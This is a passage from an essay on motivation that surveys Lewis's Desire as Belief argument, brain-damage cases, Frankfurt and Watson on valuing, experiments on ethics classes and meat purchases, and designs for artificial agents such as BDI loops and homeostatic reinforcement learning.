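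Stefánsson and Bradley think invariance is false even without such a hint, because it conflicts with the decision theory Lewis was using. That theory, which Richard Jeffrey developed, measures how welcome a piece of news would be, and good news is less welcome the more a person expects it. Suppose the woman thinks the world would be 8 units better if her brother gave up meat. If she thinks it 50% likely that he will, the news that he has is worth 4 units to her, because it is that much better than what she expected. At 90%, it is worth only 0.8, and if she is certain, it is worth nothing. Stefánsson and Bradley note a similar claim in Plato's *Symposium*, where Socrates says that people cannot desire what they already have.

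Giving up invariance does not save the simple thesis, though, because Stefánsson and Bradley also refute every version of it with only two levels of goodness. In *Desire, belief and expectation*, Broome (1991) proposes a better thesis, that a rational person's desire for something matches its *expected* goodness. If the woman thinks her brother's giving up meat is equally likely to do 10 units of good or 2, the strength of her desire for it should be 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 2 = 6. Broome thinks that Humeans and their opponents should both accept this, and that it is consistent with decision theory.

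Campbell accepts invariance for the sake of argument but objects to the table. He derives from Lewis's own principles that, if Desire as Belief is true, the probability that an act is good must equal the probability that something good happens *given* the act. The woman's probability that it would be good for her brother to give up meat would then already be conditional on his giving it up. Learning that he had done so couldn't change it, so her beliefs could never have had the structure the table gives them. A defender of Lewis has a good reply, because Lewis had argued years earlier that no single claim can have a probability that always matches a conditional probability in this way. Campbell answers that this would be a new argument against Desire as Belief, and that philosophers still dispute the earlier result.

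Hájek and Pettit try to avoid Lewis's conclusion by reconsidering the meaning of "good". Lewis assumes that the claim "this is good" stays the same while the woman's beliefs change. On some ethical theories, though, what she means by it depends partly on her own state of mind, as what she means by "here" depends on where she is. The claim could then shift along with her beliefs and keep the equality true. Lewis anticipated this response and thought it too easy, because nothing would make the shifting claim about what is objectively good. Hájek and Pettit reply that the original question was whether beliefs are necessarily connected with desires, not whether goodness is objective.

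*David Hume, David Lewis, and Decision Theory* (1997) strengthens Lewis's result but also lists several ways his opponents could resist it. For example, the argument might apply only to impossibly ideal reasoners, or decision theory may be unable to express what his opponents believe.

The argument is probably best read as refuting one exact formula for how a rational person's beliefs and desires should fit together. Stefánsson and Bradley observe that the formula would be hopeless as a description of ordinary people, who often fail to want what they think is good, but they think a Humean could accept it as a rule of rationality. Neither Lewis's proof nor the replies to it answer the causal question of whether the woman's judgement can make her stop eating meat.

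### People who judge well and act badly

Some people with damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, behind the lower part of the forehead, keep their intelligence and ability to reason but make bad decisions in many parts of their lives. They also show little compassion, shame or guilt, and researchers sometimes call their condition acquired sociopathy.

These patients might be a counterexample to the view that anyone who makes a moral judgement necessarily has some motivation to act on it, even if self-interest or something else overrides it. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral judgment and motivation* calls this strong motivational internalism. The view has some appeal. If a man agreed after a long argument that eating meat was wrong, and then ordered a steak without hesitation, his friends would wonder whether he had meant it.

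Roskies (2003), in *Are ethical judgments intrinsically motivational?*, argues that internalists must either weaken their claim until it is no longer interesting or keep a strong claim that the patients show to be false. The patients answer moral questions as other people do, but she thinks their judgements do not motivate them.

The philosopher Michael Cholbi objected that the patients may not believe what they say. Someone can work out what follows from a moral claim without accepting it, as an atheist can with a religious doctrine. In *Patients With Ventromedial Frontal Damage Have Moral Beliefs*, Roskies (2006) replies that this ability would not be enough to answer the questions. A person who knows only that selling people is wrong *if* enslaving them is wrong cannot say whether selling people is wrong, whereas the patients can. Cholbi could say the patients merely suppose that slavery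 is wrong, but he would then have to explain why damage to this region turned a lifelong belief into a supposition with the same content.

Cholbi also argued that the patients have trouble understanding other people's minds and may therefore be unreliable about their own. Roskies answers that the evidence concerns their difficulty in recognising emotions, and that a person can know her own beliefs without being especially good at detecting other people's. In her account, the ventromedial cortex is necessary for learning moral concepts, and it normally connects moral thinking to the systems for emotion and motivation. People who suffer the damage early in life never learn the concepts properly, whereas people who suffer it as adults keep the concepts but lose the connection. She compares the adults to patients with damage to the hippocampus, who cannot form new memories but still remember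 their childhoods, and nobody doubts that these patients believe what they remember.

Other critics question whether the patients judge normally. Young, Bechara and colleagues (2010), in *Damage to ventromedial prefrontal cortex impairs judgment of harmful intent*, found that the patients judge failed attempts at harm abnormally, and earlier work had found that they give abnormal answers to moral dilemmas. *Defending internalists from acquired sociopaths* (2017) proposes that the patients may make weaker judgements about what they ought to do, in which case an internalist would expect them to be less motivated. This objection is better than Cholbi's because there is independent evidence that some of the patients' judgements are unusual. It is less convincing for simple questions, such as whether it is wrong to sell people, because the patients answer these like everyone else.

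It is also unclear whether the patients lack moral motivation entirely. *Human ventromedial prefrontal cortex is necessary for prosocial motivation* (Lockwood, Cutler and colleagues, 2024) compared 25 patients with this damage with 15 patients who had damage elsewhere and 40 people with no brain damage. On each trial, participants could rest for one credit or squeeze a handgrip at 30% to 70% of their maximum strength for two to ten credits. The credits were worth money and went to the participant on half the trials and to a stranger on the other half.

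The patients with ventromedial damage earned about as much for themselves as the others did. They earned about 27% less for the stranger than the healthy participants did, and 24% less than the patients with damage elsewhere. They also chose to work for the stranger less often and squeezed less hard when they did. The three groups had similar levels of general apathy, so these patients had not simply become less willing to do things.

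The experiment by Lockwood and colleagues shows that this damage can weaken the motivation to help others while leaving self-interest intact. It doesn't show that the patients thought they ought to help, because the researchers didn't ask for moral judgements. The patients also still did some work for a stranger, and strong internalism requires only that people who judge that they ought to help have some motivation to do so. Damage near the midline went with less helping, but damage further to the side went with relatively more. Lockwood and colleagues suggest that such differences within the region may explain why earlier, smaller studies disagreed.

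If Roskies is right, a moral judgement does not guarantee motivation, and these patients' judgements are not besires. This does not show that the woman needed an earlier desire in order to give up meat, because on Roskies's account moral thinking normally causes motivation if the pathway is intact.

### People who hardly start anything

Auto-activation deficit affects motivation much more broadly. The French neurologist Dominique Laplane described it in the 1980s in patients with damage on both sides of the basal ganglia, the group of deep brain structures that includes the striatum. A patient may sit in a chair for hours without speaking or doing anything. If asked afterwards what he was thinking about, he may say that his mind was empty and that he wasn't bored. Yet he answers questions sensibly, and he can get up and lay the table normally if someone tells him to.

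In 2008 Liane Schmidt and colleagues tested such patients with a handgrip. The patients squeezed harder or more gently when told to, but the chance of winning more money had little effect on how hard they squeezed. Their skin still responded to the larger sums, which suggests that they noticed what was at stake.

Neither side in the debate about desire can easily explain these patients. A Humean would expect a man to call his daughter at some point if he wants to see her and knows where the telephone is, and a critic of Humeanism would expect the same if he judges that he ought to call. If he does nothing all day and then calls as soon as his wife suggests it, he seems to have had what either theory requires but lacked whatever normally gets people to start acting. But he may not have had the relevant thought while he was sitting there. If his mind was empty, he made no judgement that could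 have failed to move him, and his desire to see his daughter was a standing desire that nothing activated.

Auto-activation deficit is also relevant to what a desire is. The Stanford Encyclopedia notes that Galen Strawson's creatures, which can feel but are not disposed to act, might include real people with neurological injuries. Patients with auto-activation deficit are not quite an example, since they are still disposed to act when someone prompts them. A defender of the action-based theory could therefore say that they have desires but now need prompting to act on them.

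### Is wanting a kind of predicting?

Humeans and most of their critics assume that believing and wanting are different, even if one state might do both, but some supporters of predictive processing do not. According to this theory, the brain constantly predicts the signals it will receive from the senses and the rest of the body, and works to reduce its prediction errors. It can change the prediction, as when someone expects milk in the fridge and sees none, or it can make the prediction come true. When a person reaches for a glass, her brain predicts how the glass will feel in her hand, and her muscles move until she feels it. Hershberger explained his chicks' behaviour in a similar way.

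On this view, a desire is a prediction that a person fulfils by acting. The woman who gave up meat has come to think of herself as someone who doesn't eat it, so she predicts that she will have the lentils, and she orders them. The theory would explain how a change of mind changes behaviour without adding a separate desire, and it would need only one type of mental state instead of two.

But people expect many things they don't want. A smoker who has failed to quit six times may fully expect to smoke tomorrow and still want not to. If wanting is only predicting, it is hard to explain what his wish to quit is, or why he throws his cigarettes away. People also want things they don't expect, as the woman might want her brother to give up meat while being almost sure he won't.

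A supporter of the theory could answer that only some predictions are desires, namely those the brain keeps despite contrary evidence and acts to fulfil. On this view, the smoker has a stubborn prediction that he will be a non-smoker and a more realistic one about tomorrow. This reply is sensible, but the stubborn prediction has the direction of fit that Smith attributes to desires, so the reply brings back the distinction between belief and desire under a different name.

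Junker (2025), in *How We Think*, finds both positions among supporters of predictive processing. In one version of the theory, beliefs and desires are the same kind of state, which would be a major change to the usual explanations of action. The other version keeps them separate, and some of its mathematical models represent what an agent wants as a set of probabilities, distinct from the probabilities of what will happen. For example, the woman's forecast for dinner at her parents' house might be 0.7 for roast beef and 0.3 for something vegetarian, while the probabilities that represent what she wants and guide her choices are 0.1 and 0.9. Modelers can call both sets predictions, but only the first represents what she expects to happen.

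Junker concludes that supporters have to choose between a simpler theory and a complete explanation of agency, which requires beliefs and desires to have different roles. If they keep the two sets of numbers separate, they still have to explain how a person who concludes that eating meat is wrong could thereby change the set that guides her choices, not just her forecast of what she will eat.

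## Can reflection change what a person acts on?

A person who thinks about something she wants may learn that her plan for getting it won't work and look for a better one. This changes how she pursues her goal but not the goal itself. She may also conclude that the thing isn't worth having. That conclusion could weaken the want, stop her acting on it without weakening it, or make no difference to her behaviour.

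Suppose a woman addicted to heroin wants a dose but wishes she didn't. Most people would say she doesn't value heroin, however much she wants it. Philosophers have explained this in at least four ways, which differ on what has to change in a person before her values have changed.

### The addict who wishes she did not want the drug

Harry Frankfurt discussed a similar case in *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person* (1971). The woman craves heroin but also wants to stay clean, and she wants the desire to stay clean to be the one that moves her. Frankfurt called this last desire a second-order volition, which is more than wanting to have a certain desire. He imagined a doctor who treats addicts and wants to feel a craving for the drug so that he can understand his patients, but who doesn't want the craving to make him take it. The doctor therefore has no second-order volition in favour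 of the craving.

Frankfurt called a creature without second-order volitions a wanton. Lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare contrast the unwilling addict with a wanton one. The wanton addict may also want both a dose and a clear head for work, but he doesn't care which of these conflicting desires he acts on. Frankfurt counted animals and young children as wantons, and thought that second-order volitions are what make someone a person. The notes describe this as a bit stipulative, since an adult who had none would presumably still be a person. Campolo has since borrowed the word "wanton" for a model of artificial agents.

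On Frankfurt's theory, a person has free will if she has the will she wants. The woman's will isn't free, because the craving moves her when she wants it not to. The wanton's will isn't free either, according to a page on Frankfurt from Pomona College, because he has no preferences about what his will should be. Reflection could turn a wanton addict into an unwilling one. Frankfurt would count that as an important change, even if the addict kept taking as much heroin as before.

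In *Free Agency*, Watson (1975) objected that a desire about desires is still only a desire. If the woman has a craving and wishes it would not move her, the wish is one more desire in the conflict, and it is unclear why it should count as her own view when the craving does not. She might also want to be moved by the wish, but that desire would raise the same question. Frankfurt answered that a person can end the series by committing herself decisively to one of her desires. Watson thought this was arbitrary. If a commitment is enough, the woman could commit herself to staying clean without having any desires about her desires.

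Watson instead separated what people want from what they judge to be worth wanting. In a calm and honest moment, the woman thinks a life without heroin would be better. This judgement is about heroin and her life, not about her desires, so it doesn't start a series of desires about desires. Watson's account also seems closer to how people deliberate. Someone deciding whether to take a job abroad usually asks whether the job is worth taking, and rarely asks which of her desires she would like to act on.

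But a person can judge something to be good without valuing it, as Watson later accepted. The woman might think sobriety is better only because her parents drilled that into her, and feel no attachment to the opinion. In an essay on Frankfurt's work, Watson distinguished what people care about from what they endorse. Metapsychology's *Agency and Answerability*, a review of his collected essays, explains that he separated both from motives whose force doesn't depend on either. The woman could crave heroin, care about a brother who takes it with her, and endorse a life without it, and all three could conflict. Frankfurt replied that this picture was too evaluative, because people don't always need to assess their desires. By then he had also declined to offer his own theory as an account of valuing. *Desires and Beliefs* (2014) notes that he denied that a desire being one's own can explain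 what it is to value something.

In *Dispositional Theories of Value* (1989), David Lewis explained valuing through second-order desires, arguing that to value something is to desire to desire it. He also used an addict as his example. The addict desires the drugged state but desires not to desire it. He doesn't desire ordinary sobriety, but he would like to, so Lewis concluded that he values sobriety. Lewis required that the second-order desire be held for its own sake, so his account doesn't imply that Frankfurt's doctor values the drug. The doctor wants to desire it only as a means to understanding his patients.

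Watson's objection has less force against Lewis, who was not trying to say which desires are truly the woman's own. Lewis wanted valuing to be a kind of desire because he thought it had to be a favourable attitude, and a belief might leave a person indifferent. But his theory has trouble with people who don't think about their desires. A man may be devoted to his garden for forty years without ever having wanted to want to tend it.

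Samuel Scheffler's essay *Valuing* (2010) combines several of these elements. On his account, valuing a thing involves believing that it is good, being emotionally vulnerable to what happens to it, regarding those emotions as appropriate, and tending to treat facts about it as reasons for acting. If the woman values her sobriety, she will be open to pride after a clean month and distress after a relapse, and will think both feelings are justified. When someone offers her a dose, she will see her month clean as a reason to refuse. She might also feel miserable about missing a dose, but not think that heroin deserves this reaction.

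Scheffler's account explains how someone can think opera is valuable without valuing it, as when she would not mind if the opera house closed. The account may not fit small children, who seem to value their toys before they can judge whether an emotion is appropriate. For adults, though, it has an advantage over the other accounts because it lets reflection partly change a person's values. An argument could change what someone believes is good while her emotions and her reasons for acting stay much the same. She would then report a new value on a questionnaire, but her behaviour would not show it.

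### Teaching students about the ethics of meat

Until recently, researchers had hardly tested whether studying ethics changes what people do. *Do Ethics Classes Influence Student Behavior?* (Schwitzgebel, 2013) found four relevant studies: two laboratory studies of honesty and two economics studies of donations to student charities. They suggested that ethics classes have no overall effect, but were too little evidence to settle the question.

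In *Do ethics classes influence student behavior?*, Schwitzgebel, Cokelet and Singer (2020) reported what they believed was the first controlled study of whether ordinary philosophy teaching affects real-world behaviour. The study was partly a test of their conflicting predictions. Peter Singer, the best-known philosophical critic of meat-eating, and Bradford Cokelet expected students who had studied the ethics of eating meat to buy much less of it, while Eric Schwitzgebel expected no detectable difference.

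The study took place in four large philosophy courses at the University of California, Riverside. For one week, about half of the discussion groups studied the ethics of eating meat, and the rest studied the ethics of giving to charity. Students in the meat groups read a ten-page article by James Rachels, who argues that the pleasure of eating meat doesn't justify the suffering of farmed animals. They discussed it for fifty minutes and received a link to an optional eleven-minute film with footage from factory farms. About a week later, students could answer an anonymous questionnaire for extra credit.

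Among the students who had studied meat, 43% agreed that eating factory-farmed meat is unethical, compared with 29% of those who had studied charity. To see what students ate, the researchers obtained 13,642 receipts for campus purchases that 495 of the students had made with their student cards. They focused on purchases of at least $4.99 because cheaper ones were often drinks and snacks.

| Share of purchases containing meat | Before | After |
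|---|---|---|
| Meat students, all purchases | 28.1% | 24.8% |
| Charity students, all purchases | 27.9% | 28.7% |
| Meat students, $4.99 or more | 51.6% | 45.3% |
| Charity students, $4.99 or more | 51.6% | 51.9% |

The drop among students in the meat group is unlikely to be due to chance, and it did not shrink over the several weeks that had enough receipts to measure it. Schwitzgebel's prediction was wrong, which makes the result a little more credible than if all three researchers had expected it.

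The study also has weaknesses. Students did not know in advance which groups would discuss meat, but the researchers could not assign them to groups fully at random, particularly in the autumn courses. The receipts covered a minority of students and only some of the campus restaurants, and they became available too late for the researchers to register their analysis in advance. The researchers' original plan was to give every student a $10 voucher for a campus restaurant with prominent vegan options and measure what they bought. Among those who used the voucher, the same share of each group, 10%, chose something without meat. Only a third of students used it, so a modest effect could easily have gone unnoticed.

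Schwitzgebel, Cokelet and Singer (2023), in *Students Eat Less Meat After Studying Meat Ethics*, repeated the experiment with 730 students, all of whom read and discussed Rachels's article. The share who called eating factory-farmed meat unethical rose from 37% to 54%. Among the 113 students whose receipts the researchers had, meat fell from 51% to 42% of larger purchases. It stayed almost the same among 226 students who were not taking the courses. This time the researchers registered their main analyses beforehand. The comparison group is weaker than in the 2020 study, though, because students who choose a philosophy course may differ from those who don't.

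### Was it the argument?

The 2020 study could not determine why the students bought less meat. The article might have persuaded them, but the film or the descriptions of farms might have disgusted them. They might also have felt social pressure, since all the teachers who led the discussions about meat were vegetarians.

The 2023 study tested the role of disgust by showing the film at the start of about half of the discussions. If disgust or pity were the main cause, the film should have made a large difference. It had no detectable effect on students' opinions, and it didn't increase the share who anonymously promised to avoid factory-farmed meat for 24 hours (36% with the film, 41% without). Purchases did change more among students who saw the film. Meat fell from 51% to 37% of their larger purchases, compared with a fall from 50% to 47% among the other students, which could be chance.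 When the researchers counted purchases of every size, meat also fell among students who had not seen the film, from 30% to 25%, but this result only just reached statistical significance.

So the film may have affected what students bought without affecting their opinions. This would make sense if a student who remembers the footage finds ham less appetising, whatever she has concluded about Rachels's argument. Disgust may also have moved students who didn't see the film, because an article about how farmers raise pigs can be upsetting too.

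In *Comparing the Effect of Rational and Emotional Appeals on Donation Behavior* (2020), Matthew Lindauer and colleagues separated argument from emotion more cleanly. They gave some people a version of Singer's argument that refusing to help distant strangers is like letting a child drown in front of you, and showed others a picture of one child in need. Both appeals could increase donations, and neither was detectably better. Yet the charity students at Riverside, who had read a different article by Singer, were slightly less inclined than the meat students to say they would avoid spending large sums on luxuries. An argument that asks for a small donation may work better than one that asks people to give up most of their comforts.

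Social pressure is harder to rule out. In the 2023 study, most of the teachers ate meat, and their students reduced their meat purchases about as much as the vegetarian teachers' students did, so a vegetarian teacher's influence can't fully explain the effect. But students whose teacher told them she was vegetarian had somewhat more favourable opinions of vegetarianism than students whose teacher told them she wasn't. Classmates seem to have had an influence too. The proportion of students who made the 24-hour promise ranged from 5% in one group to 79% in another, and one teacher saw a student stand up and announce that they would make the promise, which seemed to encourage others. Students buying lunch two weeks later are less exposed to this pressure, although they may still eat with people from the class.

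Another possibility is rationalisation, in which people use an argument to justify what they already wanted to do. Some students may have wanted to eat less meat to save money or lose weight, and used Rachels's article to justify it. These motives can't by themselves explain why meat purchases fell only among students who had studied the subject, because the other students were presumably just as likely to have them. But the article might have prompted students to act on a motive they already had, without giving them a new one. Or students might have made a more definite plan, such as choosing the vegetarian option at lunch the next day. Those who already thought that eating meat was wrong could have done this without changing their minds.

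The 2020 figures suggest that changes of mind were not the whole explanation. The teaching had apparently brought about 14% of the students over to the view that eating factory-farmed meat is unethical, the difference between 43% and 29%. Meat fell by 6.3 percentage points as a share of all the meat students' larger purchases. If only the newly convinced had changed what they bought, each of them would have had to cut meat by

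6.3 ÷ 0.14 = 45 percentage points

That would have cut meat from about 52% of their purchases to 7%, which is close to vegetarian. Schwitzgebel and colleagues looked for new vegetarians among the students with enough receipts and found one likely case. Most of the decline seems to have come from many students eating slightly less meat. The calculation is rough because the receipts and questionnaires covered different sets of students, but it implies that some people bought less meat without changing sides. They may have become more confident in an opinion they already held, or less sure that eating meat was harmless.

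Students' opinions also predicted their purchases poorly. The correlation between agreeing that factory-farmed meat is unethical and the share of purchases that contained meat was −0.13, so differences in opinion accounted for less than 2% of the variation in purchases (the correlation squared). The correlation is probably weak partly because one questionnaire answer and a few receipts are unreliable measures of what someone thinks and eats. Any student who has always disapproved of meat and always eaten it also weakens the correlation, but her case doesn't show what happens when people change their minds.

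There is good evidence that the classes changed what students bought. There is much weaker evidence that a new moral judgement caused the change, as Campolo's claim about judgements would require.

### How long the change lasts

Jalil, Tasoff and Vargas Bustamante (2023), in *Low-cost climate-change informational intervention reduces meat consumption among students for 3 years*, have the longest record of purchases. They randomly assigned whole economics classes at Occidental College in Los Angeles to one of two groups. Students in the first group heard a fifty-minute talk about meat, climate change and health, and the speaker ended by urging them to eat less meat. They also received a list of the plant-based meals in the college's dining halls. The second group heard about economic inequality.

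Accounts of the first year differ. Schwitzgebel and colleagues report that meat purchases among students who heard the talk had roughly returned to their earlier level by the end of the year. The Vegan Society's *Eating to Save the Planet* reports that the effect was strongest in the first semester but remained significant all year. The longer study used more than 103,000 meals bought by 213 students. Relative to the other classes, meals became 4.6 percentage points less likely to contain meat in the first year, 6.4 points less likely in the second and 9.7 points less likely in the third.

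The effect didn't necessarily grow, because students who responded less may have graduated earlier. Among the 145 who bought meals in all three years, the reductions were more even, at 7.5, 7.9 and 9.7 points. This is still remarkable for a single talk. But there were only about ten classes, so a few unusual ones could have influenced the result. Also, before the talk, the students who heard it bought meat in 59% of their meals, compared with 66% for the others, though the analysis adjusts for each student's earlier habits.

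The talk is also an imperfect test of ethical reflection. A student who already cared about her health and the climate could have changed her diet because she learned that meat was bad for both, without changing her values. The list of meals made it easier to act on what she had learned. Jalil and colleagues describe the talk as partly information and partly exhortation.

Experiments designed to change values have also reported lasting effects. In the 1960s, Milton Rokeach told American students that their fellow students ranked freedom far above equality, and suggested that those fellow students cared more about their own freedom than about other people's. In *Long-Range Experimental Modification of Values, Attitudes, and Behavior* (1971), he reported that the students he told this still ranked equality higher more than a year later. They were also more likely than other students to respond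 to a letter from a civil rights organisation that arrived months after the experiment and didn't mention it. Sharon Arieli, Adam Grant and Lilach Sagiv used exercises in which people persuaded themselves that helping others was important. *Convincing Yourself to Care About Others* (2014) found that the change in participants' values was still present four weeks later. In a separate experiment, it found that participants were also more willing to volunteer, but this doesn't show that the willingness lasted.

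In other studies, people changed their attitudes but not their diets. *Testing a novel multicomponent intervention to reduce meat consumption in young men* describes a study in which researchers told people that meat-eating goes with support for social hierarchy. Those who rejected hierarchy became more negative about meat, but three weeks later they were eating as much of it as before. This failure is particularly relevant because the message connected meat to a value they already held. *Interventions targeting conscious determinants of human behaviour* reviews a much larger trial, in which about 970 people had access to web pages with reasons and practical advice for eating less beef. Eight weeks later, they reported eating no less beef than before, while a similarly sized group without access reported eating less.

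That trial relied on food diaries, which can mislead in either direction. In *Two Birds, One Stone*, people who received messages about health or the environment reported eating less red and processed meat. A month later, the control group, which received no such messages, also reported eating less. Keeping a diary may have been enough to change what they ate, or at least what they reported.

### Newer trials and a disputed summary

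Hankins, Balhatchet and colleagues (2025) recorded real meal choices in *Educational Presentations Reduce Meat Consumption Across Two Universities*. In Edinburgh, 22 people used a free café voucher after watching a film of about forty minutes on farming and the environment, and 16 of them chose a meal without meat. Of the 17 who used a voucher after watching a film on renewable energy, five did. The difference is striking, but the sample was less than half the size the researchers wanted, and they had to leave out the many people who didn't use their vouchers.

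In their second experiment, 102 students at another British university chose a meal for a formal dinner. About 20% of those who had seen a film on either the environmental or the ethical case against animal farming chose the vegan meal, and nobody in the control group did. Neither film had a statistically significant effect by itself. Each experiment measured only one meal, so Hankins and colleagues can't tell whether anyone's diet changed.

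A recent meta-analysis of randomised trials is much less encouraging. It found that attempts to reduce consumption of all meat and animal products had an average effect of about *d* = 0.07, which would place the average person in a treatment group ahead of only about 53% of the control group. According to Faunalytics' *Convincing People To Stop Eating Meat Isn’t Easy*, the effect was 0.25, more than three times as large, when the aim was only to reduce red and processed meat. But people might meet that aim by eating more chicken and fish, which would make little sense as a response to an argument about animal suffering.

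*Evaluation 2 of "Meaningfully reducing consumption of meat and animal products"* (Jan, 2025) criticises the meta-analysis for leaving out small studies, guessing at some effect sizes and not seriously assessing the risk of bias. Some of these choices could have made the average too low. Leaving out small studies is easier to defend, since journals are more likely to publish a small study if it finds something dramatic. The average also covers many methods besides ethical argument, so it doesn't contradict the Riverside results. But given that average, it would be unwise to expect the same effect elsewhere. Both Riverside studies and the Occidental one involved students in southern California, where vegetarian food is easy to find and many people already sympathise with the arguments.

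### Stated values and ordinary conduct

Outside experiments, people's values and attitudes moderately predict their behaviour. Stephen Kraus's meta-analysis *Attitudes and the Prediction of Behavior* (1995) covered 88 studies and found an average correlation of 0.38 between attitudes and behaviour, or about 14% of the variation in behaviour. This relation is weaker than the one between intentions and behaviour, which makes sense if people can approve of exercise without intending to do any.

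How closely people's behaviour matches their values also depends on the value. In *Values and Behavior* (2003), Anat Bardi and Shalom Schwartz compared how important people said various values were to them with how often they acted in ways that express them. In some of their studies, partners or acquaintances rated the behaviour. People who valued tradition or excitement were much more likely than others to act accordingly, but the relation was weak for kindness, achievement, security and conformity. Bardi and Schwartz suggest that social norms explain the difference. Nearly everyone is under pressure to be kind to friends, so people who care little about kindness behave much like those who care a lot. Few people are pressured to go skydiving, so those who do mostly value excitement.

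If reflection strongly influenced conduct, professional ethicists should behave better than other professors, since they spend years thinking about what is right. Schwitzgebel and Joshua Rust compared the two groups in a series of studies, which Schwitzgebel and colleagues summarise. Ethicists were no better at giving to charity, donating blood, answering students' emails or keeping in touch with their mothers. They were no less likely to litter or to be rude at conferences, and library books on ethics were no less likely to be stolen than other books.

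Meat again provides the clearest comparison between opinion and behaviour. In a survey that Schwitzgebel and Rust published in 2014, 60% of ethicists said that regularly eating the meat of mammals was morally bad, compared with 19% of professors outside philosophy. But 37% of the ethicists had eaten such meat at their last evening meal, compared with 45% of the professors outside philosophy, a difference that could be due to chance. Philipp Schönegger and Johannes Wagner later surveyed 417 professors in German-speaking countries. They too found that ethicists behaved no better on most issues, but the ethicists in their survey were more critical of eating meat and reported eating less of it.

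None of these studies randomly assigned people to careers in ethics. People who find it hard to behave well might be especially drawn to the subject, and reflection could have raised their behaviour to average. This explanation seems a little convenient as a defence of ethics, but comparing professions can't rule it out. Professors in other departments also think about how to live, so the studies compare more reflection with less, not with none.

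Schwitzgebel and colleagues suggest two ways to reconcile the findings on ethicists with those on students. People may aim to behave about as well as those around them, whatever they think is right. Ethicists mostly live among people who eat meat, and a new argument in a journal doesn't change that, whereas a class discussion can change what a student thinks her friends find normal, and so how she behaves. Alternatively, professors may be set in their ways, having made any changes philosophy was going to produce while they were still students. Jalil and colleagues' study included only fifteen students in their final year of college, so finding no effect among them is weak evidence for this second explanation.

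## How have artificial agents been given drives, goals and plans?

The students who bought less meat could have been moved by a new judgement, by disgust or by their classmates, and nobody could directly observe which. The designer of an artificial agent, a program or robot that takes in information about its surroundings and chooses actions, has to decide what counts as a goal, how a goal leads to action and what, if anything, can change it. Building an agent is therefore a good way to find gaps in a theory of motivation, because the designer has to make every decision the theory leaves open.

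Designers have borrowed from theories of intention, bodily need and personal values. In most of the agents they have built, people supply the ultimate goals. Campolo has proposed agents that could revise their own ultimate goals.

### Beliefs, desires and intentions in a loop

Belief-desire-intention agents, or BDI agents, borrow Bratman's theory that an intention is a commitment that limits later deliberation. Their beliefs, desires and intentions are usually entries in lists that the program consults. Agiollo and Omicini (2025), in *Integrating Machine Learning into Belief-Desire-Intention Agents*, describe the cycle that such a program repeats:

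1. Sensors supply new information.
2. The program updates its beliefs and tries to remove any contradictions.
3. From its beliefs and existing intentions, it generates desires, which are states of the world to bring about.
4. It filters out desires that it can't achieve or that conflict with others. The desires it adopts become intentions.
5. It selects a plan for an intention and carries out an action.

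Suppose a hospital robot has medicine to deliver upstairs and a battery at 30%. It desires both to deliver the medicine and to recharge. It can't do both at once, so it adopts the delivery as its intention and selects a plan that uses the lift. If the lift is broken, the robot updates its beliefs and selects a plan that uses the ramp, or drops the delivery and recharges. Its desires may conflict, but its intentions must be consistent, as Bratman thought human intentions should be.

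In most BDI systems, programmers write the plans in advance. The robot picks a plan that fits the situation, and one plan can call on others. A model-based planner would instead work out what each possible movement would lead to.

Bratman thought people should reconsider their decisions sometimes but not constantly. In *Commitment and Effectiveness of Situated Agents* (1991), David Kinny and Michael Georgeff studied how often agents should reconsider by simulating agents that moved around a grid and scored points by reaching holes that appeared and disappeared. "Bold" agents finished their current plan before reconsidering, while "cautious" agents reconsidered after every step. Bold agents did better when the grid changed slowly, and cautious agents did better when it changed fast.

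Suppose an agent's plan for reaching a hole has ten steps, each step takes one unit of time, and reconsidering the plan takes half a unit. A bold agent, which doesn't reconsider until it has finished the plan, reaches the hole in 10 units. A cautious agent, which reconsiders after every step, takes about 15. But if the hole vanishes during the third step, the bold agent wastes all 10 units, while the cautious one gives up after 4.5.

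The result supports Bratman's view that a tendency to stick to decisions can benefit an agent overall. It doesn't bear on temptation, because the holes in the grid did not become briefly more attractive as an agent approached them, as crisps do to a hungry shopper.

### Where do a BDI agent's desires come from?

Bratman's theory explains what a person does with her desires but not why she has them, and the BDI design has the same limitation. A programmer typically writes rules to generate an agent's desires, such as one that creates a desire to recharge when the battery falls below 20%. Agiollo and Omicini also use "desires" to cover an agent's goals, preferences and values, so the basic design doesn't distinguish what an agent wants from what it values.

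A program could instead learn which desires to generate, but researchers have rarely tried this. Of the 98 papers that Agiollo and Omicini surveyed on combining machine learning with BDI or similar agents, 81 dealt with representing beliefs, planning or both. Only seven dealt with revising beliefs, and Agiollo and Omicini describe work on generating desires as still lacking. They suggest that researchers avoid these tasks because someone has to be able to check the results. A learned system that generates a bad goal could do more harm than one that misidentifies a chair, because the goal could misdirect everything the agent does afterwards.

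The survey is incomplete because it covered only the first five pages of results for each search. It also included many systems whose designers never used the terms "belief" or "desire". Half of the papers relied on large language models, which are programs trained on huge amounts of text to predict what comes next. Agiollo and Omicini worry that designers who rely on such models will stop distinguishing between beliefs, goals and intentions. That would make it harder to tell which part of an agent needs correcting when it does something wrong.

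### Reward as a return to a set point

Mehdi Keramati and Boris Gutkin offered an explanation of where some ends come from in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability* (2014). They combined Hull's idea that animals act to reduce drives with the modern theory of learning from reward. As in Juechems and Summerfield's account, reward depends on the body's set points. Drive is the body's distance from them, and reward is the amount by which an outcome reduces drive:

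reward = drive before − drive after

Suppose the set point for energy is 10 and drive is the distance from it. An animal at level 6 has a drive of 4. A meal of 3 units takes it to level 9, where its drive is 1, so the reward is 4 − 1 = 3. If the animal eats the same meal at level 9, it overshoots to level 12. Its drive rises from 1 to 2, and the reward is 1 − 2 = −1.

The animal then learns from these rewards in the usual way, by adjusting the stored value of whatever it did.

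A starving animal values food more than a slightly hungry one does, but a model in which drive equals the distance from the ideal level can't explain this. If the ideal level is 10 and a meal adds 3, the meal's reward is 3 whether the animal starts at level 2 or level 6. Keramati and Gutkin therefore let drive increase faster than distance. If drive is the square of the distance, the reward is 4² − 1² = 15 at level 6 and 8² − 5² = 39 at level 2.

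They also proved that an agent that seeks reward in this way will keep its body stable, provided that it gives less weight to later rewards. For example, if drive is measured as simple distance, an animal with a drive of 4 gets a reward of 4 by eating until its drive is 0. If it first fasts until its drive is 6, it gets −2 for fasting and then 6 for eating, which still totals 4 without the weighting. But if a reward one step later counts for only 0.9 as much, fasting first brings −2 + 0.9 × 6 = 3.4, so the animal does better to eat straight away.

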